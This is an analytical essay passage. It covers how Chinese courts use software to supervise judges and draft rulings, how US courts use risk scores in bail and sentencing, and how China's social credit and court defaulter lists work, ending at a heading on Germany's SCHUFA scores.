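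1. When the court registers a case, the software extracts the details and compares them with lists of warning signs, using a decision tree (a chain of if/then questions). The signs include a labour dispute with many claimants, a criminal gang, or a government department of the court's own rank as one of the parties.
2. If the case matches, the platform sends it to a court leader. It can also alert the court one level up, which may take over the supervision or leave it to the lower court.
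3. The leader chooses a measure from a fixed list or decides that the case needs no supervision. The platform records the choice and the reasons. It also records a failure to respond.
4. The leader can follow the case, read the file, attend the hearing and even replace the judge, but can't rewrite the ruling. If the leader disagrees with it, the case goes to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee, a group of its senior members.
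5. Throughout the case, the platform logs every procedural step that the judge takes. If the judge misses a deadline, it can freeze the case until a leader has reviewed it.

Jiangxi's high court built a larger platform for the whole province. It also screens new cases and sends sensitive ones to a leader, who has to choose a measure on the platform. According to the official report, AI does the screening. Other alerts have simpler triggers. When a higher court overturns a ruling or sends it back, the platform notifies the original judge and asks for a reply. The two judges can then argue about it online. Cases that exceed a time limit go into a separate database for supervision. The platform also checks for procedural errors at 41 points where the court sees a risk of misconduct. Higher courts can use the resulting data to evaluate both judges and leaders.

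Both platforms therefore monitor the supervisors as well as the judges. A leader who uses the system to help a friend win a case leaves a permanent record, and one who would rather avoid a politically difficult case can't pretend not to have seen it. This monitoring is stronger evidence of a wish to control officials than anything known about the welfare systems in Jordan or Kazakhstan. The platforms also fit the prediction that autocracies keep people in charge of politically sensitive decisions, since the software finds those cases and passes them to people.

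Democracies can also monitor judges closely. Papagianneas notes that Reichman, Sagy and Balaban found something similar in Israel, where a fully digital court system makes judges strictly follow approved steps. China seems more distinctive in how its platforms handle politically sensitive cases and who can then get involved. Yibin's rules formally protect the judge's independence, but a leader who can replace a judge, though not overrule one, still has a lot of influence.

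Papagianneas acknowledges that he studied official reports and rules, not what judges and leaders do with the platforms. Court officials wrote the reports, and the judiciary chose the two cases because it considered them successes. Even so, officials admit in the Jiangxi report that some local courts made little use of the platform. Lower-court judges were reluctant to defend their rulings against a higher court, and higher-court judges disliked it when they did.

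Papagianneas cites other research which found that leaders avoided recording even lawful interventions, because a record might trigger an investigation and damage everyone's careers. A platform makes it harder to intervene without leaving a record, but leaders can still do so in private conversation.

### Searches, warnings and drafts

Most judges spend most of their time on cases that are of no interest to leaders. For these, courts have other software meant to keep rulings consistent. In the March 2026 essay *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo draws on fieldwork and documents to identify three main tools.

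Before ruling, a judge must review similar earlier cases that an algorithm has selected, and the system flags departures from them. Court authorities, rather than the law, often determine which cases count as similar.

Another is a warning when a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings or from official guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. The high court of Jiangsu province has one of the better-documented systems. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it predicts a sentence from the case file, compares it with the judge's sentence, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose it predicts 20 months for a theft and the judge decides on 30. The judge's sentence is 50 per cent higher, so a threshold of 30 per cent would trigger a warning. (These figures are invented.)

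The warning shows that the two sentences differ, but not which one is wrong. The judge may have been careless or taken a bribe, or may have noticed something about the defendant that is missing from the data. If judges adjust their sentences to avoid warnings, the adjusted sentences enter the record that later software learns from. The record could then make judges appear to agree more than they do.

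The third tool Luo describes drafts the whole judgment, from the facts to the verdict, using preset templates. Luo calls it experimental but growing rapidly. Judges at one court in Jiangsu called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it gave them little room to add their own views.

Luo thinks these tools make judges reason backwards, from a recommended outcome to the precedents that support it, and that keyword filters may reject unusual claims at the start. Both effects are plausible, but Luo doesn't say how many courts use each tool or how often judges depart from its recommendations.

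### Must judges justify a deviation?

Luo also writes that judges have to justify deviations to their court's leaders before they can proceed. The main national policy on AI in courts, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is milder. Article 10 tells courts to support the development of software that warns of deviations, but doesn't require judges to justify them. Under article 5, AI results are only for reference, both in judging cases and in supervising judges, and anyone may decline to use the software. Press accounts have sometimes presented the practice Luo describes as a national rule that a judge must explain every rejection of the computer's advice.

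The rules on sensitive cases come closer to such a duty. If a ruling may conflict with an earlier one, a leader can ask the judge to report on the case or reconsider the decision. But the leader doesn't have to ask, and a software warning alone doesn't oblige the judge to explain anything. Luo cites no national rule requiring judges to justify every flagged deviation, and the Jiangsu warning system is provincial, so that duty appears to be local.

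That difference matters for generalising about China, because its courts vary a lot in their equipment. It matters less to a judge whose own court has the rule. Even without the rule, a warning that a superior can see may make a judge hesitate.

Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, warn that judges may also make their drafts match the system's settings on the surface while using their discretion in other ways. They add that researchers have studied this too little. If judges often do this, the official figures exaggerate the software's influence.

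### Consistent with what?

Lim and Akdemir compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. The common law courts mostly test AI case by case, when an opposing lawyer finds an invented precedent or a judge punishes someone for citing one. China tries to make the whole system reliable in advance by controlling the material the software uses. A criminal sentence can then be correct by the system's standards but wrong for a particular defendant.

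The material comes largely from published judgments, but Chinese courts don't publish all of their judgments and have taken some controversial ones offline. A judge who searches for precedents in a politically awkward area may therefore find only the ones the authorities are happy with. Neither the judge nor the parties can easily challenge the selection.

Lim and Akdemir accept that the scale of China's court system explains part of its demand for AI. Thousands of courts with judges of uneven ability need common reference points, and a democracy with as many cases might want similar software. But they point out that scale doesn't explain why the authorities filter the data politically. A court that only wanted accuracy would include the controversial cases and check their quality.

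This seems right, although the filtering probably matters little in the average loan dispute. It matters more when a citizen sues the government. The filtering also gives court software a version of the data problem that Yang found in Chinese censorship.

Ideology may add to the enthusiasm for AI in China's courts. Papagianneas's dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, argues that China's political and intellectual elite believes government has to be scientific to be fair and legitimate, and expects automation to turn justice into a science. On that view, a judge's discretion looks more like a source of error than a safeguard.

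### Who writes the judgment in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, a technology centre of about 17 million people, has gone further than most cities. Its intermediate court introduced a system based on large language models in June 2024. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe how a court in the city uses a language model to write judicial opinions, arguably the first systematic use of this kind in the world. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into the final judgment.

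This arrangement is hard to place on the scale of delegation from informing an official to deciding alone, because the model doesn't recommend a decision but supplies the reasons for it. The losing party and an appeal court will read those reasons. Liu and Li expect the arrangement to last however good AI becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

One concern about judges using AI to draft their reasons is that it strengthens whatever they already believed. A judge who favours the lender in a loan dispute might notice, while writing out the reasons, that the contract doesn't support the interest rate. A model that starts from the judge's conclusion may instead produce a fluent argument for it. Liu told the HKU Bulletin that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", and that this might make judges reflect less (*Technology in the Courtroom*, 2025).

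In an experiment with real judges, Liu and Li tested whether AI reinforces judicial bias. The evidence was mixed, so the risk remains plausible but unconfirmed. The *HKU Bulletin* reports the research more confidently, as a finding that AI may reinforce judicial bias.

Before the judge reaches a decision, the Shenzhen system also analyses the facts, identifies the key issues, finds precedents, and records and examines what the parties say during the hearing, according to Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said that in one complex case it had found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted further questions and helped settle a long dispute in a single hearing.

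That is the best argument for the system, and a good one, because a tired judge might have missed the discrepancy. But it also means the software may shape which facts and questions seem important before the judge makes an "initial" decision. The model could then influence the same outcome it is later used to justify.

### What 744 cases per judge means

Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, as Zheng (2026) reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. The figures come from a social media post by the court that built the AI system. The court also announced that dozens more Chinese cities would introduce the system.

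The size of the increase depends on the starting point. The court's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, which makes the rise about 50 per cent. But Xinhua reported in 2024 that the city's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each, which would make it about 25 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, such as cases handled and cases closed.

From July to September 2024, just after the launch, Shenzhen's courts closed 31 per cent more civil and commercial cases than a year before, while the number closed per judge rose by 48.5 per cent. If both figures cover the same cases, the courts had about 12 per cent fewer judges handling them. Part of the increase per judge would then come from having fewer judges, who might have had to work faster with or without AI.

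Still, the system probably saves a lot of time. Xinhua reports that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. Much of that work is routine. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each of 744 cases, compared with about four hours for each of 495. The judge therefore has more time to think about each case than before only if the software has removed more than about 80 minutes of typing and filing from the average case.

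The court's figure doesn't show which of these possibilities is right, and it doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme also produced far more decisions per official, many of them wrong. Better evidence would include appeal rates, judges' changes to the model's drafts, and the data on overturned rulings that platforms like Jiangxi's already collect.

National adoption figures have the same weakness. Sprick's April 2026 essay *AI for China's Courts* cites a 2023 official report in which over 97 per cent of courts had software that suggests similar cases, 98 per cent used "generative AI" and 91 per cent had sentencing tools. A court can count as a user just because the tool is installed on its computers. The 98 per cent figure probably includes older software that fills in templates, since courts had only just begun to try large language models.

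### A limit on delegation, or a way to blame judges?

Under the 2022 policy of China's Supreme People's Court, AI may never replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances, and whoever makes the decision is accountable for it. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in his annual report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026, saying that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Liu Guixiang, another judge of the court, had warned in September 2025 of bias, opacity and leaks of private data, according to Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025).

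There are good reasons to take the court's rule seriously. The court has kept to it for more than three years, even as language models became much better at legal work and the case for letting them decide small claims grew stronger. In Shenzhen, the model writes only after the judge has decided. The party also has its own interest in the rule, because it wants someone in each sensitive case who understands the political situation, can respond to a leader's concerns and can be punished for getting it wrong.

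But the same rule can keep the blame on judges while their discretion shrinks. A judge who gets a warning and thinks the software is wrong is formally responsible for life whether or not they follow it, but following it is safer. If the ruling later causes trouble, a judge who followed the software will have made the same choice as many colleagues, while one who ignored it will have a warning on record. Sprick suggests that judges may find it comforting to let AI "share responsibility" for difficult decisions, although the official rule gives them no such protection.

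The people who choose the data and set the thresholds gain influence over thousands of cases without signing any of the rulings. In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced a language model, Faxin. Its training data included almost 160 million published judgments, a smaller set of selected and edited cases, legal texts and an internal advice service for court staff. Sprick quotes marketing material that promises a "correct political orientation". According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the Shenzhen system is built on the Supreme People's Court's AI model. Discretion also moved to the system's designers in the case of the Dutch student grants, but a Dutch court could reject their reading of the law, whereas China's highest court is one of the designers.

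Although the software weakens judges in some ways, it can also protect them from their superiors, because a leader who wants a favour for a local company has to explain why this case should differ from similar ones. Ordinary people may benefit too, if the alternative is a judge who takes bribes. Automated checks can also restrain the police. In Shanghai, a system called 206 checks that criminal case files contain the required evidence. This is useful, though one police officer surely exaggerated in 2019 by saying that the system had made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence.

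The official limit on AI seems real for sensitive cases, where leaders want to keep the choice for themselves. It is probably much weaker in routine cases, which are the great majority. Judges have the legal right to disagree with the software, but a judge who handles 744 cases a year, gets a draft within minutes and is warned about unusual sentencing decisions has little time or reason to do so.

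## Risk scores in American courts

Judges setting bail in the United States may spend only a few minutes on a case, far less than Shenzhen's judges do. Many first see a computed risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on earlier defendants with similar records. Other judges see such scores when sentencing. For both bail and sentencing, judges use the software's information or recommendation but make the decision themselves.

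### From points to advice

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) describes the bail tool Kentucky used until 2013, a checklist of yes/no questions. Most concerned the defendant's criminal record, such as whether they had missed court before or had another case pending. A few concerned the current charge or personal details such as a verified local address. Court staff added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard only the level, so a defendant with 13 points was presented as the same risk as one with 6 and a lower risk than one with 14.

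Somebody also has to decide what a judge should do at each risk level. From June 2011, a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched their existing practice. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the advice was lenient only because legislators had chosen a high cut-off.

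More than 40 counties use a similar tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it uses nine factors, mostly from the defendant's criminal record, and considers age but not race or gender. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime on six-point scales, and gives a yes/no warning about violent crime. A local formula then combines these results with other considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends cash bail or release.

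COMPAS, a commercial tool, is harder to describe because its vendor keeps the formula secret. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to a weighted sum. They could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use to score risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

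These tools predict reoffending moderately well. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, if one defendant reoffended and another didn't, pretrial tools would give the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

### Why states adopted scores

Kentucky passed its law after the number of people incarcerated there had risen sharply over a decade. Virginia adopted sentencing scores statewide in 2002, also to reduce its number of prisoners, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Reformers also hoped that scores would make judges more consistent (Stevenson and Doleac 2018).

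No central authority decided which risk scores American courts would use or how they would use them. In Kentucky, court staff built the tool, and the legislature wrote the advice that judges received with its scores. Wisconsin's prison department selected COMPAS in 2012. A charitable foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and counties decided whether to use it. Some state legislatures required judges to see a score at sentencing, and others allowed it.

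Kentucky's legislators may well have wanted to spend less on jails, but they also wanted to change how judges behaved. So democracies also use software to influence officials, although Kentucky's legislature had much less power over its judges than China's leadership has over its own.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing that rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

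He argued on appeal that the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He said that the company's secrecy stopped him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described a group instead of him as an individual, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments against the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that appeared in the report, though not how COMPAS weighted them. The court thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if it was one factor among several. It also accepted that considering sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing Loomis.

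The court did set conditions. A judge may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. But a judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe. The judge must also explain what else supports the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

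- the company keeps the method secret
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its designers didn't develop it for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to enforce. The trial judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation, which looks much like using it to decide whether to imprison someone. The Supreme Court accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test such a statement, and a judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to make it.

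Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is no easier to check. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had received few answers about how COMPAS works and "needed all the help it could get," yet had refused to let the company file a brief.

Jordan's National Aid Fund also keeps its weights secret, so this kind of secrecy occurs in both democracies and autocracies. Loomis at least got a public ruling with reasons, and later defendants got the warnings. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

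### Kentucky: advice as cover

Kentucky's judges already heard risk levels before June 2011. The new law added the recommendation only for defendants below 14 points, so Albright could use high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The recommendation raised release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants. For defendants just below the cut-off, the recommendation made lenient decisions about 50 per cent more common.

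Judges still often departed from the advice. They had been lenient in about a third of cases before the law, and the raw increase afterward was 15 to 20 percentage points, so they must have kept demanding money in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. To override the advice, a judge only had to give the court officer on the phone a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright argues that advice mattered to judges who already knew the risk level because it reduced the blame they would face if something went wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge counts the blame for a crime by a released defendant as 10 and the harm of jailing someone as 1, and that half of the people told to pay bail stay in jail. Demanding bail then counts as an average harm of 0.5, so the judge demands it whenever the chance of a crime is above 5 per cent. If the legislature's advice halves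 the blame the judge would face, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. A defendant with an 8 per cent risk now goes free, although nobody has learned anything new about that person.

The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Judges may have followed the advice because they thought the legislature had a right to set bail policy, or because giving a reason was a nuisance.

A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without having to post bail in Kentucky initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Stevenson also found that the number of people who left jail rose only a little, while missed court dates and crime before trial increased slightly. Kentucky had switched to a different tool, the PSA, in 2013, so much of the decline happened after the change.

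The advice also widened a racial gap. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright suggests that those judges expected the advice to give them less protection from political blame.

### Virginia: disagreement about the purpose of a sentence

Virginia's tool scores people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes and recommends alternatives to prison for those at low risk. In a 2024 study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. They found no clear fall in reoffending, and the scores influenced judges less over time.

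Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise which factors predicted that judges would depart from the tool's advice. A defendant's age, marriage and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants tended to get longer ones. The association with age partly reflects a disagreement about values. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient for this reason may still have predicted the risk accurately. The racial difference is much harder to defend in this way.

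Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. That is close to what the legislature wanted. But they assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, and judges may have imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score did not reflect.

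Judges may also have nowhere else to send people. Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's judges and, in *Judging Risk* (2020), consider whether a shortage of treatment helps explain how the judges use the scores.

### The Dane County trial

Neither Kentucky nor Virginia chose at random which cases would get a score or advice, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the scores from other changes. A randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. The case number, which was effectively random, determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Cases entered the trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

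Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They could calculate the PSA's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it. The table gives the percentage of cases in each group.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without cash bail | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |
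| PSA harsher than the judge | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4 | 7.4 |

Judges' decisions agreed with the PSA in about 70 per cent of cases when they had not seen it, and in about 75.5 per cent when they had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed the PSA's advice, but that figure comes from cases where the judge never saw it.) About 25 per cent of defendants had to post cash bail, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. If judges had followed it every time, the share would have risen to about 36 per cent.

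It's difficult to tell whether the decisions were right, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Randomisation helps by making the groups comparable. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would commit a crime if released without cash bail. If 150 of these defendants do so in one group and 140 in the other, the judges in the second group must have required cash bail from ten more of them, whatever the unknown number is.

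Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA didn't significantly improve judges' decisions, either overall or within any racial group examined. Following the PSA alone would have been worse than the judges' own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

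One reason for caution is that the same judge handled cases with and without the PSA. A judge who sees the advice in half of all cases may learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the rest, which would make the two groups look more alike. Another is that the study covered only one county.

The null result falls far short of early hopes. In a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine learning algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. But that algorithm was more sophisticated than the PSA, and no judges could overrule it in the simulation.

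*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a new randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, which records all the information judges had when they decided. This should make it easier to compare judges with the tool and to improve the tool. In 2020, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, and Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023.

### What it costs a judge to depart

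In Wisconsin, *Loomis* requires a judge who uses a score to explain what else supports the sentence. Kentucky's law instead required a judge to give a reason for rejecting the advice. In Dane County, the judge could simply ignore the advice. None of these rules includes an alert to a superior, like the one some Chinese courts' software sends when a draft sentence looks unusual.

American judges are more likely to face consequences for departing from a risk score later, if a defendant they released commits a crime and the public hears about it. Albright mentions the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail killed six people. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment. In New York, some judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

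A judge who jails someone against the advice takes much less risk than one who releases someone against it, because nobody can show that the jailed person would have behaved well. Elections and newspapers therefore hold judges to account mostly for wrongful releases. In the formula for delegation, the share of the harm that returns to the decision-maker (k) is high for a wrongful release and close to zero for a wrongful detention.

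Judges' freedom to depart from the score keeps a human in control, and in Dane County it spared many people a harsher decision. It can also preserve bias, as the racial differences in Kentucky and Virginia suggest. Angelova and colleagues found both good and bad departures in a study of 62 judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of a defendant's behavior. Making the score binding would stop both groups from departing. Showing judges how their past departures turned out might help those who did worse without restraining those who did better.

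### Faulty orders and generative AI

Judges in common law countries use AI for bail and sentencing but resist using it for the core work of deciding cases, which Lim and Akdemir call a paradox. That limit is harder to enforce now that a clerk can use a language model to draft a ruling without the judge knowing.

In 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

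In interim guidance issued in July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office allowed the use of AI but warned against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. The office also told users to verify what AI produces and left individual courts to write their own policies. California went further the same month with a rule that requires any state court allowing generative AI to adopt a policy on confidentiality, bias and accuracy. The state's standard for judges' own work in deciding cases is only advisory.

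Lawyers in each case noticed the errors in the faulty ruling and told the court within weeks. That check depends on somebody with the time and training to read the ruling. In Kentucky, during the years Albright studied, judges usually set bail by phone, before any prosecutor had reviewed the charges and without the defendant present to object if the officer had added up the points wrongly.

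## Credit and trust scores in China and the European Union

China has no national score that rates every citizen, although many people outside the country believe that the government uses one algorithm to track everyone's behaviour and decide who may fly, borrow or get a good job. "Social credit" is a policy label for many separate databases, blacklists and local schemes. The blacklists mostly work by checking whether a name is on a list, which needs no machine learning.

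News reports on Chinese social credit often mixed real penalties with local experiments. Fortune (2019) described scores that could drop when people didn't pay fines or taxes, but added that no national system yet covered every citizen. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) thinks people in both China and the West came to attach their hopes and fears about digital technology to social credit.

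### The parts of social credit

One part is ordinary financial credit. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, keeps a registry of loans and repayments. Banks check an applicant's record there and usually add their own credit scoring, much as European banks would. In early 2026 the central bank offered a one-time amnesty. According to a commentary in *Economic Daily* (2026), it stopped showing overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400) each in the registry if the borrower repaid them by 31 March.

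Government agencies also keep blacklists, such as those of serious tax offenders, and share records of fines and inspections. Many of these records concern companies. Under current policy, a company listed as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, according to Interesse in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*.

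Some Chinese cities did give residents points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each person at 1,000 and added or deducted points for good and bad conduct. Under its 2016 rules, residents could lose 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online. Rongcheng's scheme came closest to the popular image of social credit, but it never became national, and the city later made it voluntary.

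Sesame Credit is a private score from Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. Scores range from 350 to 950, and users with high scores can, for example, rent some things without a deposit. A low score is not a government penalty, but Sesame Credit has used the courts' list of defaulters, which helps explain why people confused the two.

### How a debtor gets onto the court's list

The defaulter list carries some of the harshest penalties for individuals. The Supreme People's Court launched it in 2013 because Chinese courts often can't make people pay what they owe. In 2015 the losing side hadn't satisfied the judgment in 4.8 million cases, up from 3.4 million two years earlier, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2016). The Supreme People's Court later agreed on joint penalties with 43 other central bodies.

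Suppose a supplier wins a judgment for 200,000 yuan and the customer doesn't pay. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court uses a computer network to search for the customer's assets. Cao (2026) reported in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (China Daily) that more than ten agencies help find debtors and their property, and that the courts upgraded the search system in 2025.

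Chinese courts can list a debtor for an unpaid judgment only if the debtor has also behaved dishonestly, according to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018). Refusing to pay despite having the money counts as dishonest, as does hiding assets. The court must give its reasons in a written decision, which its president signs.

Software then applies most of the consequences. The debtor's name and partly hidden identity number appear online. When the debtor tries to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, the seller's system checks their identity card or passport against the list and refuses the sale. By July 2019, sellers had refused about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). Listed people also can't buy luxury goods or serve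 as company executives or legal representatives. IBTimes UK's *China Has 8.3M People Who Can't Repay Their Debts* reports that some telecom companies play callers a recorded message about the debt.

The amount delegated to software therefore varies by stage. Software helps the court search for assets, a judge decides whether to list someone, and software then carries out the penalty alone. A ticket clerk can't make an exception for someone whose mother is dying in another province. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, software decided whether people owed money.

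Debtors can evade the automatic ban. A debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, illegally bought plane and train tickets, made 25 trips abroad and spent about 300,000 yuan. After the court froze his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to a payment app and made more than 100 transfers. The court convicted him of refusing to obey its judgment, one of 4,461 such cases in 2025.

### Getting off the list, and how many people are on it

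Xinhua (2016) reported a policy under which a debtor who pays should come off the list within three days. A settlement with the creditor can also end the listing. For some kinds of dishonest conduct, the listing lasts two years and the court can extend it. Someone who thinks the court made a mistake can ask it to correct the entry and, if it refuses, ask the next higher court to reconsider, but the penalties continue in the meantime.

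Chinese courts added 2.34 million entries to the list in 2025, while 2.67 million left it through "credit repair", according to a Chinese-language report by Huanqiu (2026). For 2024, Huanqiu (2025) reported 2.46 million additions and 2.82 million removals through credit repair, and said the number of people on the list had fallen for the first time in a decade. The number fell by another 5.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report of March 2026.

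These figures don't include the size of the list, which IBTimes UK puts at about 8.3 million people. That isn't a strong source, but the number is plausible. A fall of 5.2 per cent from 8.3 million would be about 430,000 people, and removals exceeded additions by about 330,000. These two numbers needn't match exactly, because the court counts entries and one person can have several. The 2019 figure of 14.5 million is much larger because it included everyone the courts had ever listed.

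The list is shrinking because the Supreme People's Court told judges to distinguish people who won't pay from those who can't. Courts shouldn't list debtors who have no assets, and they can give others a grace period. In Anhui province, a court let an indebted food company keep trading, and the company later repaid 9 million yuan on time.

However, restrictions on debtors may have eased less than the smaller list suggests. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026* (2026) describes a separate "restricted consumption list" of people with too few assets to pay, who may not buy property or expensive travel. Someone who is no longer listed as dishonest may therefore still be unable to take a high-speed train.

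The court says the pressure of the penalties has made 18.85 million debtors meet their obligations since the list began. Some of them would surely have paid anyway, and the figure can't show how many. But a worker who finally gets unpaid wages has good reason to like the list, so it would be wrong to treat it only as a tool of repression.

### Why the centre limited local schemes

Local governments favored blacklists because they were an easy way to punish almost anything, and cities attached credit penalties to conduct such as jaywalking. This created problems for the central government too. A bank learns little from a list that contains both fraudsters and jaywalkers, and a city can use a blacklist to keep out companies from elsewhere.

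In December 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments that credit penalties needed a basis in law or national policy. A year later, national catalogues set out which information agencies could record and which penalties they could impose. In November 2022 the government published a draft social credit law that would combine much of this in one statute, with rights to object and to have a record repaired. The law had not passed by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

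China's Communist Party and State Council issued central guidelines in March 2025. The guidelines contain 23 measures and call for a system with unified rules that covers all types of entities, according to an official summary on gov.cn. Their stated aims include a unified national market and fair competition.

These limits give citizens some protection, but they also give the central government control over its local officials. A county that can invent its own blacklist has the same kind of power that officials in Henan reportedly used when they turned bank depositors' health codes red. The changes therefore fit the prediction that autocracies use automation to control officials, though here the central government had to restrict how officials used the system before it could control them.

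China is still expanding social credit. Interesse reports more blacklists in property, internet services, recruitment and energy. On 1 October 2026 the financial regulator began its own list, for conduct such as obtaining loans by fraud. According to *Economic Information Daily* (2026), the regulator must notify people before listing them and let them respond, and those who meet three conditions can apply for early removal after a year.

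The central government has also made records easier to repair. Under national rules in force since 1 April 2026, platform operators may no longer use or share a company's negative record after it has been removed, according to the law firm CMS. The tax authority took 12,028 names off its published list in the first nine months of 2026. Of those listed, 1,219 were removed early after they paid a total of 1.355 billion yuan, according to Liu Kaixiong's Chinese-language report for Xinhua (2026).

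In Beijing, software handles some removals on its own. If a company is listed for failing to file an annual report and then files it, the system removes the company without an application. It also stops displaying some records after three years and clears the records of companies that close. These and other repairs helped 285,000 businesses in the first half of 2026, according to CCTV News (2026). Officials have less to fear from automating these steps, because businesses seldom complain about losing a bad record.

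### How a German lender uses a SCHUFA score

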